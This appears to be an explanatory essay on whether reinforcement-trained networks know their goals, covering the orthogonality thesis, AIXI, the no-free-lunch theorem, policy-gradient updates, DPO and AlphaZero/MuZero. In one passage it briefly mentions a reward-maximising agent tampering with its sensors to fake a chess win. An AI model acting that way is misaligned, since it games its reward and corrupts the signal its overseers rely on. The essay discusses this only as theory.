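# Do trained neural agents know their goals, or is their reward a black box to them?

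## The orthogonality thesis, the agent with an explicit goal, and the no-free-lunch theorem

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis matters to people concerned with the risks of advanced AI because, if it is true, they cannot expect a machine to have good aims merely because it is intelligent. People discussing the thesis often picture an agent that keeps its goal in a separate component and consults that component when it plans.

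Engineers build most current AI systems differently, by training neural networks, whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values called weights. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, an algorithm samples the network's behaviour, receives a number for it (the reward) and adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Any goal that results is implicit in the weights. It is an open question in what sense such a network knows its goal, and the answer affects how much the orthogonality thesis implies about the machines people actually build.

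### Versions of the thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis the form that most later writers use. He asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent that was very good at planning how to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay would be intelligent in this sense, even if the count served no further purpose.

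Bostrom allows for some weak constraints on the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a motivation may have to play a role in an agent's decisions before it counts as the agent's own. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence.

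In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal would cripple any agent that had it if it took five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to look up each time. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. For machines that humans could build, he makes the still weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on the final goal. The twenty-year example assumes an agent that checks what its goal is.

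Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, presents a stronger form of the thesis. It holds that a goal makes an intelligent agent harder to design only to the extent that the goal is hard to achieve. In the supporting thought experiment, aliens offer humanity a fortune for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a given policy would yield, or searching for a policy that yields many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same two problems, so it need not be twisted or inefficient. Some goals are too hard for anyone to achieve. In one of Arbital's examples, no payment would help people make a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible.

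Other writers claim less. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the thesis is roughly that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that no law ties intelligence closely to motivation from the claim that nobody knows of such a law, which its author considers trivial. The author thinks the motivations of superintelligent systems might turn out to be strongly correlated even without a law.

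For trained systems, the orthogonality thesis can be split into two claims. Orthogonality in design is the claim that for any goal, someone could build a capable agent with that goal. Orthogonality at runtime is the claim that an operator can switch a single agent between arbitrary goals while it runs. A company that trained one network to win at chess and another to lose would provide some evidence for orthogonality in design, even if neither network could change its goal on request.

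*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to separating intelligence from goals. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence includes values from the start, and stories about a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic. This is plausible for organisms, but it does not refute Bostrom, who claims only that other kinds of agents are possible. The objection is stronger against confident predictions about trained networks, because what they learn also depends on what their training rewarded.

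### An agent that holds its goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, described the agent behind these arguments in a comment on Armstrong's post *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012). It generates a range of actions, predicts their consequences with a model of the world, and selects among the consequences by some criterion X. Such an explicit-goal agent has a world model, a planner, and a goal function that assigns a number to each outcome. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, call it a utility agent and define its choice as

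$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

Here $B(s\mid a)$ is the agent's estimate of the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $s$, and $u(s)$ is the value of that outcome under the goal. The planner computes the sum for each action and takes the action with the largest sum.

Imagine a controller for a small workshop with two machines. It can run machine A, run machine B or switch the power off, and the working day ends with a tray of paperclips, a tray of staples or an empty tray. Its world model is this table of probabilities:

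| Action | Paperclips | Staples | Empty tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run machine A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Run machine B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the goal function gives 1 to paperclips and 0 to everything else. The planner calculates expected values of 0.7 for running machine A, 0.2 for running machine B and 0 for switching off, so it runs machine A. If the owner changes the goal function to give 1 to staples only, the same planner gets 0.1, 0.7 and 0 from the same table and runs machine B. If only an empty tray gets 1, the values are 0.2, 0.1 and 1, and the planner switches off. The goal function can also use intermediate values. If paperclips get 1, staples 0.9 and an empty tray 0, machine A scores 0.79 and machine B scores 0.83. The controller then runs machine B, even though paperclips have the highest value, because machine B leaves the tray empty less often.

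The owner changed only the three numbers in the goal function. Armstrong notes that the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true for an AI of this design, since one could replace its utility function with any other. The design also gives orthogonality at runtime, because the replacement can happen between one decision and the next. But Armstrong adds that many designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function to replace, and looks for arguments that cover those harder cases.

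### Armstrong's argument from AIXI

To show that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist at all, Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it acts, then receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, who devised the model, writes its choice in cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles in one line:

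$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment, $U$ is a universal computer that runs it, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. AIXI discards programs that conflict with what it has seen, and the remaining weighted programs are its world model. The bracket is the sum of future rewards. The alternating maxima and sums are the planner, which picks the best action at each future step and averages over what the environment might send back. No computer can run AIXI exactly, though computable approximations exist.

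Any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal that is given when the world meets the goal. AIXI can take any reward signal and maximise it at least as well as any other agent, up to a finite constant. Armstrong concludes that the orthogonality thesis holds in theory. To extend the argument to physically possible agents, he imagines asking an AIXI-like super-agent to design an AI that fits into our world and accomplishes the super-agent's goals. If the super-agent can succeed, the AI it designs is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not.

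Anyone who denies the thesis for some goal G must then accept several strong claims: a designer with unlimited intelligence would fail to build an efficient agent with goal G, a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years to try, and no pattern of reinforcement learning could train such an agent.

Training cannot produce a capable agent with goal G if no such agent can exist. But even if one can exist, practical training methods may never find it. Armstrong acknowledges that his paper does not prove the orthogonality thesis for agents that humans could build.

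AIXI also lacks an explicit goal of the kind the workshop controller has. Its formula includes incoming rewards but no function $u$ that the agent could apply to an outcome. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI does not know the true reward function, and that it treats every computable reward function as a hypothesis and initially considers simple ones more likely. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with chess. A utility agent tries to reach winning positions on the board, whereas a sufficiently intelligent agent that maximises reward would tamper with its sensors so that they always report a win.

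For a similar reason, Arbital warns that AIXI-tl, a computable variant, can only pursue direct functions of its sense data, and that it would be hard to give it a goal about objects in the world, such as diamonds. So the AIXI argument supports free choice of reward signal more strongly than free choice of goal. Armstrong's second argument avoids this problem by imagining a being outside the universe that can compute the future and advises an obedient agent inside it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) also analyses agents in this family that seek a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge instead of reward.

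### The no-free-lunch theorem

Now suppose the aliens pay for something but never say what. People could still try things and see what they were paid, but they could no longer work out in advance which policy would earn more. Each attempt would be a black-box query, which returns the policy's score but not the rule behind it.

The best-known result about this predicament comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They proved that any two black-box search methods perform equally well when one averages over all possible objective functions, where an objective function is a rule that gives every candidate a score. A method that beats random guessing on some functions must do worse than guessing on others. Even a method that always moves towards higher scores has, on this average, no advantage in finding the maximum over one that always moves towards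 lower scores. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem as

$$\sum_{f\in\mathcal F}\delta\big(k,\,c(Y(f,m,a))\big)=\sum_{f\in\mathcal F}\delta\big(k,\,c(Y(f,m,b))\big)$$

The set $\mathcal F$ contains every function from a finite set of candidates to a finite set of scores. Here $a$ and $b$ are any two search methods that never test a candidate twice, and $Y(f,m,a)$ is the list of scores that method $a$ gets from its first $m$ tests on function $f$. The measure $c$ turns that list into a grade, such as the best score so far, and $\delta$ is 1 when the grade equals $k$ and 0 otherwise. Each side of the equation counts the functions on which one method gets grade $k$, and the two counts are equal for every $k$.

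To see why, consider four candidates that each score 0 or 1, which gives sixteen possible scoring functions. A searcher can test two different candidates and wants to find one that scores 1. Whichever candidate it tests first, eight of the sixteen functions give that candidate a 1. If the score is 0, eight functions remain, and each untested candidate scores 1 in exactly four of them. Every method therefore succeeds on twelve of the sixteen functions. The choice of the second candidate makes no difference because, across all sixteen functions, the first score gives no information about the other scores.

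The no-free-lunch theorem assumes a searcher that learns about its objective only from the scores of the candidates it tests. Wolpert and Macready compare methods by the number of distinct candidates they test, not by computing time. The theorem covers evolutionary algorithms, which mutate candidates and keep the better ones, but not branch and bound, which uses the costs of partial solutions. If a partial route is already longer than a known complete route, a route planner using branch and bound can reject every way of finishing it without scoring any of them. This requires knowing that the score is calculated by adding distances, as well as having access to the scores themselves.

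The workshop controller has that kind of knowledge. It has the goal function and a table that connects actions to outcomes, so it can compare actions before trying any. But having the goal function does not always make the search easy. Wolpert and Macready point out that a function can be fully specified without anyone knowing where its highest or lowest values are. The hash goal is an extreme example, because one can write it in a single line and still have no better method than trial and error.

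Some people have used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence is impossible. The usual reply, which the introductory AI-risk website AISafety.info also gives, is that an AI has to perform well only in our universe, which has a great deal of structure. This seems right, but Wolpert and Macready caution that structure helps only if the search method reflects it. AIXI shows how a method can do that while its reward stays hidden. It too has to learn from a signal what earns reward, but it starts with a bias towards simple environments and reward functions, and Genewein and colleagues describe it as optimal on an average that has the same bias.

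### Whether the theorem returns for trained systems

An agent with an explicit goal can evaluate that goal itself. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm submits a piece of behaviour and gets back a number, and the rule that produced the number may be a program, a human judge or another neural network. In the basic set-up, nobody shows the network that rule during training. On its face, this is the kind of blind search that the no-free-lunch theorem describes. If the theorem applied in full, training would do no better than guesswork on average over all reward functions, and nothing in training would correspond to the ease with which an explicit-goal agent can be given a new goal.

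Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied to Yudkowsky's comment with a related worry that the only practical way to build a superintelligence might severely constrain the goals it can have. Dai's examples were evolutionary methods and uploaded human minds that modify themselves, but the same could be true of training by reward. According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also sees a significant chance that powerful systems can stably hold only some goals, for instance because only direct functions of sense data can be supervised well enough when a system retrains itself.

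Whether the no-free-lunch theorem applies after all depends on its exact conditions. Whatever those are, the training algorithm searches for weights, while the finished network searches for actions. An algorithm that only queries a reward might still produce a network that carries a usable version of the goal, so a limit on the algorithm does not necessarily apply to the network.

The other is that the theorem averages over far more functions than the goals the thesis is about. If the candidates are 300-bit strings, there are about $2\times10^{90}$ of them, and almost every function on them has no description much shorter than the complete list of scores. Armstrong's restricted thesis already excludes goals that complex, so the average alone doesn't refute it.

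### Three senses of knowing a goal

The question whether a trained network knows its goal runs together three abilities that an agent can have separately.

An agent has access to its goal if it can work out how good a given outcome is, whether real or imagined. A chess program with a routine that recognises checkmate has access, because it can apply the routine to positions that have never arisen on the board. Everitt and Hutter's utility agent must have access too, since it evaluates its utility function itself.

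An agent represents a goal if it has an internal state for that goal and the state guides what it does. A thermostat's setting is such a state, since raising it from 18 to 22 degrees makes the heating run longer. The thermostat has essentially no access to its goal, because it responds only to the temperature it is measuring and cannot evaluate one it might bring about. Bostrom's remark that a motivation may have to play a part in an agent's decisions is a condition on representation.

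Report is the ability to state the goal. A salesperson who works for the quarterly bonus, and says so when asked, can report that goal. The chess program cannot report its goal unless somebody adds a component that produces sentences about what the program is doing.

The no-free-lunch theorem is relevant to access because it describes a searcher that must submit each candidate for evaluation to learn its score. It implies nothing about whether a network has an internal state for its goal or can put the goal into words. People often have some of these abilities without the others. Bostrom suggests that humans let their final goals drift partly because they do not know precisely what those goals are, yet the goals still guide what they do.

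## How a reward signal changes a network's weights

A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that a trained network computes. It usually gives each available action a probability, and the system picks its action at random according to those probabilities. Policy-gradient methods make a sampled action more or less likely in proportion to the reward it received. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented the basic version, called REINFORCE. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces today's main policy-gradient methods for training language models back to REINFORCE.

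### One update, step by step

Suppose a network chooses between three actions, A, B and C. It computes one number for each action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all three exponentials. All three logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 1/3. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the logits as the weights.

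1. The algorithm samples an action from the policy. Say it draws A.
2. It submits A to the reward function and gets back a number, here 1.
3. It computes the gradient of the logarithm of A's probability, which is the rate at which that logarithm would change if each logit went up slightly. For a softmax this is 1 minus the action's probability for the sampled action, and minus the action's probability for every other one. The gradient is therefore (2/3, −1/3, −1/3).
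4. It multiplies the gradient by the reward and by a step size. Both are 1 here, so the numbers stay the same.
5. It adds the result to the logits.

The new logits are 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. The probability of A has risen from 0.33 to about 0.58, and B and C have each fallen to about 0.21. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have reduced A's probability to about 0.16.

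In a real network, the logits depend on weights in many layers. Backpropagation computes each weight's effect by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. In a language model, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Any reward function that returned 1 for A would have caused the same update. One such function might give 1 to A and 0 to B and C. Another might give 1 to A, 100 to B and 0 to C. Under the second function, this update lowers the expected reward from about 33.7 to about 21.8. The 100 doesn't affect the calculation until the algorithm draws B. Over many samples it would draw B, and the large rewards for B would outweigh the small ones for A.

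### Why the formula contains no derivative of the reward

The algorithm is trying to increase the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)R(a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ and $R(a)$ is its reward. The gradient of this quantity is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

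The weights affect how often the network takes each action but not what the action earns, so the first step treats $R(a)$ as a constant. The second step uses the rule that the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity itself. The result is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the algorithm can estimate it by sampling a few. The worked example used a single draw. If the reward is 1 for A and 0 otherwise, the average update over the three possible draws is (0.22, −0.11, −0.11), which is the exact gradient of the expected reward.

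The formula differentiates only the policy and uses the reward as a multiplier, so it contains no derivative of the reward function. Mohamed and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, point out that this estimator uses only the final value of the function it optimises, so it works with any function whose outcome we can simulate. For tasks with several steps, Shen and colleagues show that the probabilities describing the environment also drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the weights. A policy-gradient algorithm needs neither the goal function nor the table of action outcomes that the workshop controller needed.

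Other estimators do use the slope of the reward. For example, a system might choose a steering angle $a$ and receive a reward of $-(a-3)^2$, which is highest at $a = 3$. If it tries an angle of 2, a policy-gradient algorithm gets only the number −1, which doesn't show whether to increase or decrease the angle. An algorithm that could differentiate the reward would also get a slope of 2, which means that a larger angle would be better. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) calls this the pathwise-derivative estimator. It is usually less noisy, but it requires a differentiable reward and a differentiable route from the weights to the action.

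The two estimators agree on average when the policy consists of a central action plus random noise and the reward is differentiable, an older result that Asadulaev and colleagues use. In the example, angles slightly above 2 get a slightly higher reward than angles slightly below it, so an algorithm can estimate the slope from many samples but not from one. It can therefore learn about the shape of a black-box reward by querying it many times.

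The updates are noisy, but a baseline can reduce the noise. Cho (2025), in the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, shows that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled action. The expected reward is a good choice. Suppose actions A, B and C are equally likely and earn 1, 2 and 0, so the expected reward is 1. With that baseline, drawing A changes nothing, drawing B raises B's probability to 0.58, and drawing C lowers C's to 0.16. Without it, drawing A would lower the probability of B, which earns more. Williams notes that when rewards are always positive and there is no baseline, even a very simple network has some chance of settling permanently on the worse of two actions.

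Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for training language models to reason, takes its baseline from a batch of answers to the same question. It subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If one answer out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the adjusted rewards are about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Rewards of 10 and 0 would give almost the same values. The update therefore preserves only how the sampled answers compare with one another, not the size of the original rewards. If all four answers earn the same reward, the adjusted rewards are all zero.

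### What the algorithm has and what the network has

The training algorithm has full access to the policy, which it needs to calculate how each weight affects the probability of an action. It has no such access to the reward function. The 2015 paper *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* formally calls such a function a zeroth-order black box, meaning that a user can query its value at any point but not its gradient. Williams likewise describes the expected reward as a well-defined function of the weights that is unknown to the learning system.

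Designers often hide the reward function from an agent by convention. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reward Machines* that somebody has to program the reward function, even for a robot in the real world, and then usually gives it to the agent as a black box. They see little reason to hide it, and propose a format that shows the agent the function's structure.

In standard training, the network receives a situation, such as an image or a prompt, and outputs probabilities. After the network acts, the training algorithm obtains the reward and uses it outside the network as a multiplier when computing changes to the network's weights. The reward affects the network only through these changes. It is not one of the network's inputs, although researchers can build networks that do receive past rewards. The network never queries its reward, so people who say that an agent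 does are confusing the network with the algorithm.

Those weight changes can leave out much of the information in the reward function. With enough training, the three-action network would choose A almost every time whether A earned 1 and the others 0, or A earned 5 and the others 4, so we could not tell from its final probabilities which reward function had produced them. A large network trained on many varied tasks might store much more about its reward, and researchers disagree about whether such networks come to pursue reward itself.

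### Other ways to train

Training methods differ in how much of the objective the algorithm can determine on its own and in which parts of the system are still used after training.

| Method | What the algorithm queries | What it can compute itself | What runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Rewards for sampled actions | The policy's gradient | The policy |
| Supervised learning | Nothing, once it has labelled examples | The loss for any output on those examples, and its gradient | The trained network |
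| Evolution strategies | Rewards for randomly altered networks | The alterations it made | The policy |
| Backpropagation through a reward model | True rewards, to fit the model | The model's estimate and its gradient | The policy |
| Actor-critic methods | Rewards for sampled actions | The policy's gradient and an estimate of future reward | Usually the policy alone |
| Direct preference optimisation | Choices between pairs of responses | A loss based on those choices, and its gradient | The policy |
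| AlphaZero | Nothing beyond the rules of the game | The result of any finished game | The network, the search and the rules |
| MuZero | Rewards and results from play | Learned predictions of them | The network and the search |

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare learning from reward to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. Each reading rates the current spot but doesn't show which way to move. In the supervised version of the task, someone would tell the caller where reception is best in a set of example locations.

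The three-action network shows how learning from a label differs from learning from reward. If a label marks A as correct, the usual supervised loss is the negative logarithm of A's probability, and one step on it changes the logits by (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Drawing A and receiving a reward of 1 produces the same update. The label produces this update every time, but a network learning from reward starts out drawing B or C two times in three, and then it earns 0 and does not change. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts with accuracy as the reward for an image classifier and derives the standard supervised loss from it. The derivation works because, with the label, the accuracy of every possible answer can be calculated without trying any of them.

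Even so, the classifier receives only the image when it makes a prediction. The training algorithm can differentiate the loss function, but this does not give the network a loss function it can apply to its own answers. A network trained on a fully known objective can therefore have no more access to that objective than a policy trained on a hidden reward has to its reward.

Evolution strategies also treat the network as a black box. The algorithm makes many copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and scores each copy. It then moves the original weights towards the noise added to the high-scoring copies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes the approach as needing only forward passes, which means running the network without backpropagation.

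Evolution strategies work better on large models than many researchers expected. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to adjust every weight in language models with up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 altered copies per round. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights went from 10.0% accuracy to 60.5%, while the best policy-gradient result for the same model was 32.5%. All these models had already learned a great deal from text, so the experiment does not show that random changes could have built such a model from scratch.

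**Learned reward models.** An algorithm can also learn an approximation of the reward and differentiate that. Williams credits Munro with an early version from 1987, which learns to predict reward from the system's inputs and outputs and then backpropagates through the prediction. Because the algorithm follows the slope of an estimate, the policy will exploit any place where the estimate is too high. Barto and Dietterich point out that the estimate can be poor in most places and still be very helpful, as long as it peaks in the same place as the true reward. *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017) relies less on the approximation, using it to improve the gradient estimate while still querying the true function.

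A reward function can serve as a black box in training even when developers can inspect it. Companies that train language models on human feedback often fit a reward model to people's preferences. They have all of its weights, so in principle they could examine how it arrives at a score, but the usual policy-gradient methods use only the score. One obstacle to using more is that a language model samples discrete tokens, and Asadulaev and colleagues note that derivatives cannot pass through the sampling step.

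**Critics.** Actor-critic methods train a second component, the critic, to predict reward. The actor is the policy. Cho introduces the critic as a practical substitute for the ideal baseline, since computing the true expected reward would mean querying every possible output. In tasks with many steps, a critic also lets the algorithm give credit to an action before the final reward arrives. It does this with the temporal-difference error,

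$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction of future reward from the current situation, $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after a chess move that earns nothing immediately. Without discounting, the error is 0.3, and the algorithm makes the move more likely.

A critic's prediction depends on the reward rule, the behaviour of the environment and the policy's later choices. A high value might mean that the present situation is rewarding or that it tends to lead to one that is. The critic therefore forecasts reward rather than copying the reward function. In most actor-critic systems, the actor can run without the critic after training.

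Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen, still predict reward after training. The network estimates the total future reward of each available action, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. Calling the reward a complete black box to such a network would be misleading, because the network predicts it. However, the estimates apply to actions in the situation the network is given, and if someone changed the reward function, they would stay the same until the network was trained further.

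Rafailov and colleagues introduced **direct preference optimisation** in 2023 to train on preferences without a separate reward model. Shen and colleagues place it outside the policy-gradient family because it replaces expected reward with an objective derived directly from preference data. Each example in that data is a prompt with two responses, one of which a judge preferred.

The method starts from a common objective for language models, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model. The size of the penalty depends on a number $\beta$. For any reward function there is a formula for the policy that does best on this objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

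$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term is the implicit reward, which is high for responses that training has made more likely. The algorithm adjusts the weights until differences in implicit reward predict the judge's choices.

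Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the reference model gives each of two short answers a probability of 0.2, and training changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1. The first answer's implicit reward is then higher by $\log 2-\log\tfrac12\approx1.39$, so the predicted chance that the judge prefers it is 80%.

Anyone with both models can score any response this way. The trained network normally lacks the reference model's probabilities when it runs, so it cannot simply do the same calculation. The formula also assigns an implicit reward to practically any pair of language models, whatever process produced them. An implicit reward therefore describes how one policy differs from another, and is weak evidence that the network has a distinct internal state for a goal.

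AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, combines a trained network with a search through possible future moves. Its programmers supplied the rules of each game, so the search can work out which position any series of moves leads to and, if the game ends there, score the result exactly. The network suggests promising moves and estimates the value of unfinished positions. It learns to do both from the search and from the results of games the program plays against itself. The complete system therefore has access to its goal, but the network on its own has only learned estimates.

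MuZero, DeepMind's later program, matched AlphaZero's strength in these games without using the rules in its search. It learns a model that predicts rewards, the value of positions and good moves, and searches using these predictions. In Atari games, it learns to predict points from the points it receives during play. In board games, which give no points along the way, it learns to predict the final result. Even when its search runs past the end of a game, it uses its learned estimate instead of checking who won. MuZero can evaluate outcomes before they happen, as an explicit-goal agent does, but it evaluates them using predictions learned from earlier rewards.

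A programmer who wanted AlphaZero to lose on purpose could reverse the scores for finished games in one line of code. The search would immediately favour losing wherever it could reach the end of a game, although the network's estimates of earlier positions would still favour winning. MuZero's search has no such line, so the programmer would have to alter its learned predictions or let it play under the new rewards until those predictions changed.

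## Whether training by reward meets the conditions of the no-free-lunch theorem

The original no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible objective function. Nobody trains networks on every possible reward function, so this version of the theorem has little bearing on real training. Later work found the exact condition under which all black-box methods perform equally well on average, and much smaller sets of functions can meet it.

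### The sharpened theorem

A set of objective functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always produces a function in the set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, when every function in a set is equally likely, all non-repeating black-box methods perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint build on this sharpened version of the no-free-lunch theorem.

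With four candidates that each score 0 or 1, the four functions that give a 1 to exactly one candidate form a closed set, because moving the 1 always produces another of the four. If we add a function that gives a 1 to the first two candidates, the set is no longer closed, because it lacks the other five ways of placing two 1s. Only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions in this example are closed, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the numbers of candidates and scores grow.

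Igel and Toussaint then dropped the assumption that every function is equally likely. They proved that all methods tie exactly when any two functions that assign the same scores to the candidates in a different order are equally likely. Suppose there are four candidates, and it is very likely that just one scores 1 and very unlikely that three do. The methods still tie if, for each number of 1s, every arrangement of them is equally likely. Knowing that good candidates are scarce doesn't make one method better than another without information about which candidates are likely to be good.

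A probability distribution picked at random meets this condition with probability zero. This is only weak evidence that training by reward doesn't meet it, because nobody picks reward functions by choosing a distribution at random. We have to look at how rewards for different behaviours are actually related.

### The other conditions

The theorem assumes finitely many candidates and scores. That assumption fits training by reward, because computers store weights with limited precision and a language model picks tokens from a finite vocabulary up to some maximum length. For functions on a continuous range, Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014) found in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* that search methods still perform equally well on average only in extreme cases, for example when the values at different points are independent of each other.

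Policy-gradient training meets the black-box condition, since the reward enters its update only as a number. But it breaks the rule against repeats, because a policy samples many of the same answers repeatedly, and does so more as it becomes more confident. Igel and Toussaint note that any method can avoid repeats if it keeps a database of past queries. Repeats don't give training an advantage, because repeating a query to a fixed reward function returns nothing new.

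Whether the theorem applies also depends on what counts as a candidate. If each setting of the weights is a candidate and its score is the policy's expected reward, the theorem does not apply. A tiny change to the weights makes only a tiny change to the expected reward, and Igel and Toussaint show that a set of functions with such a limit on steepness is not closed under permutation, which the theorem requires. This is true for any reward function, but it helps little when a policy almost never produces a rewarded answer, because the expected reward is then nearly flat around the current weights and the algorithm can find out more only by sampling answers. It is more informative to treat each complete behaviour as a candidate and test whether the reward for one gives any information about the reward for another.

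### A 20-bit target

Suppose a system outputs strings of 20 bits, and the goal is to output one particular string. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible strings.

With a yes-or-no reward, the target earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Igel and Toussaint give a formula for the average number of queries that a non-repeating search needs on a closed set of functions, which is $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ for $|X|$ candidates of which $n$ are solutions. Here it gives

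$$\frac{2^{20}+1}{2}\approx 524{,}000$$

No method can do better on average over all targets, because moving the reward of 1 to another string gives the reward function for another target. REINFORCE does worse if it starts with all strings equally likely and has no baseline. A reward of 0 then leaves its policy unchanged, so it keeps drawing strings at random, with repeats, and needs about 1,049,000 draws on average to find the target.

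Now let the reward be the number of bits that match the target. The searcher submits twenty 0s and notes the score. It then changes each bit to 1 in turn, keeping the change if the score goes up and undoing it if the score goes down. It submits the target within 21 queries. These reward functions do not form a closed set, because each one gives a score of 19 to the strings that differ from the target by one bit, and a shuffle could move those 19s to strings that share few bits with the target.

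If somebody tells the system the target, it needs no queries. The goal is the same in all three cases, but the number of trials needed to identify it ranges from zero to half a million.

### A goal with a formula that doesn't help

A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled output and is designed so that nobody can work back from the output to the input. Suppose an agent's goal is to output the only 20-bit string whose hash equals a certain value. If the agent knows the hash function and the value, it can test any string itself without querying a reward. But unless it knows a weakness in the function, it must compute about 524,000 hashes on average to find the string. An ordinary laptop can do that in about a second. For a 256-bit string, the average would be about $5.8\times10^{76}$ hashes, more than any computer could finish.

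An agent with access to its goal can replace queries with computation, and the theorem counts only queries. This makes the search easier only if the goal's formula has structure that the agent can exploit, and even then the agent may not exploit it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that people often know their objective explicitly and still search as if they didn't. For instance, someone planning a route through a particular set of cities will often run the same algorithm they would use for any other set.

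The hash example also shows that an agent's ignorance of how to reach a goal is poor evidence that it doesn't know the goal.

### Does physics restrict goals?

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, argued in 2017 that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general intelligence. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) spells out the usual reply, that our universe has structure. His main example is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the next toss of a possibly biased coin. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives heads a probability of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$, so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two thirds. If all sequences of tosses were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss, and the rule would be worthless. If coins have stable biases,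 the rule can learn the bias of any coin. People are even more general predictors, because they also notice patterns such as strict alternation.

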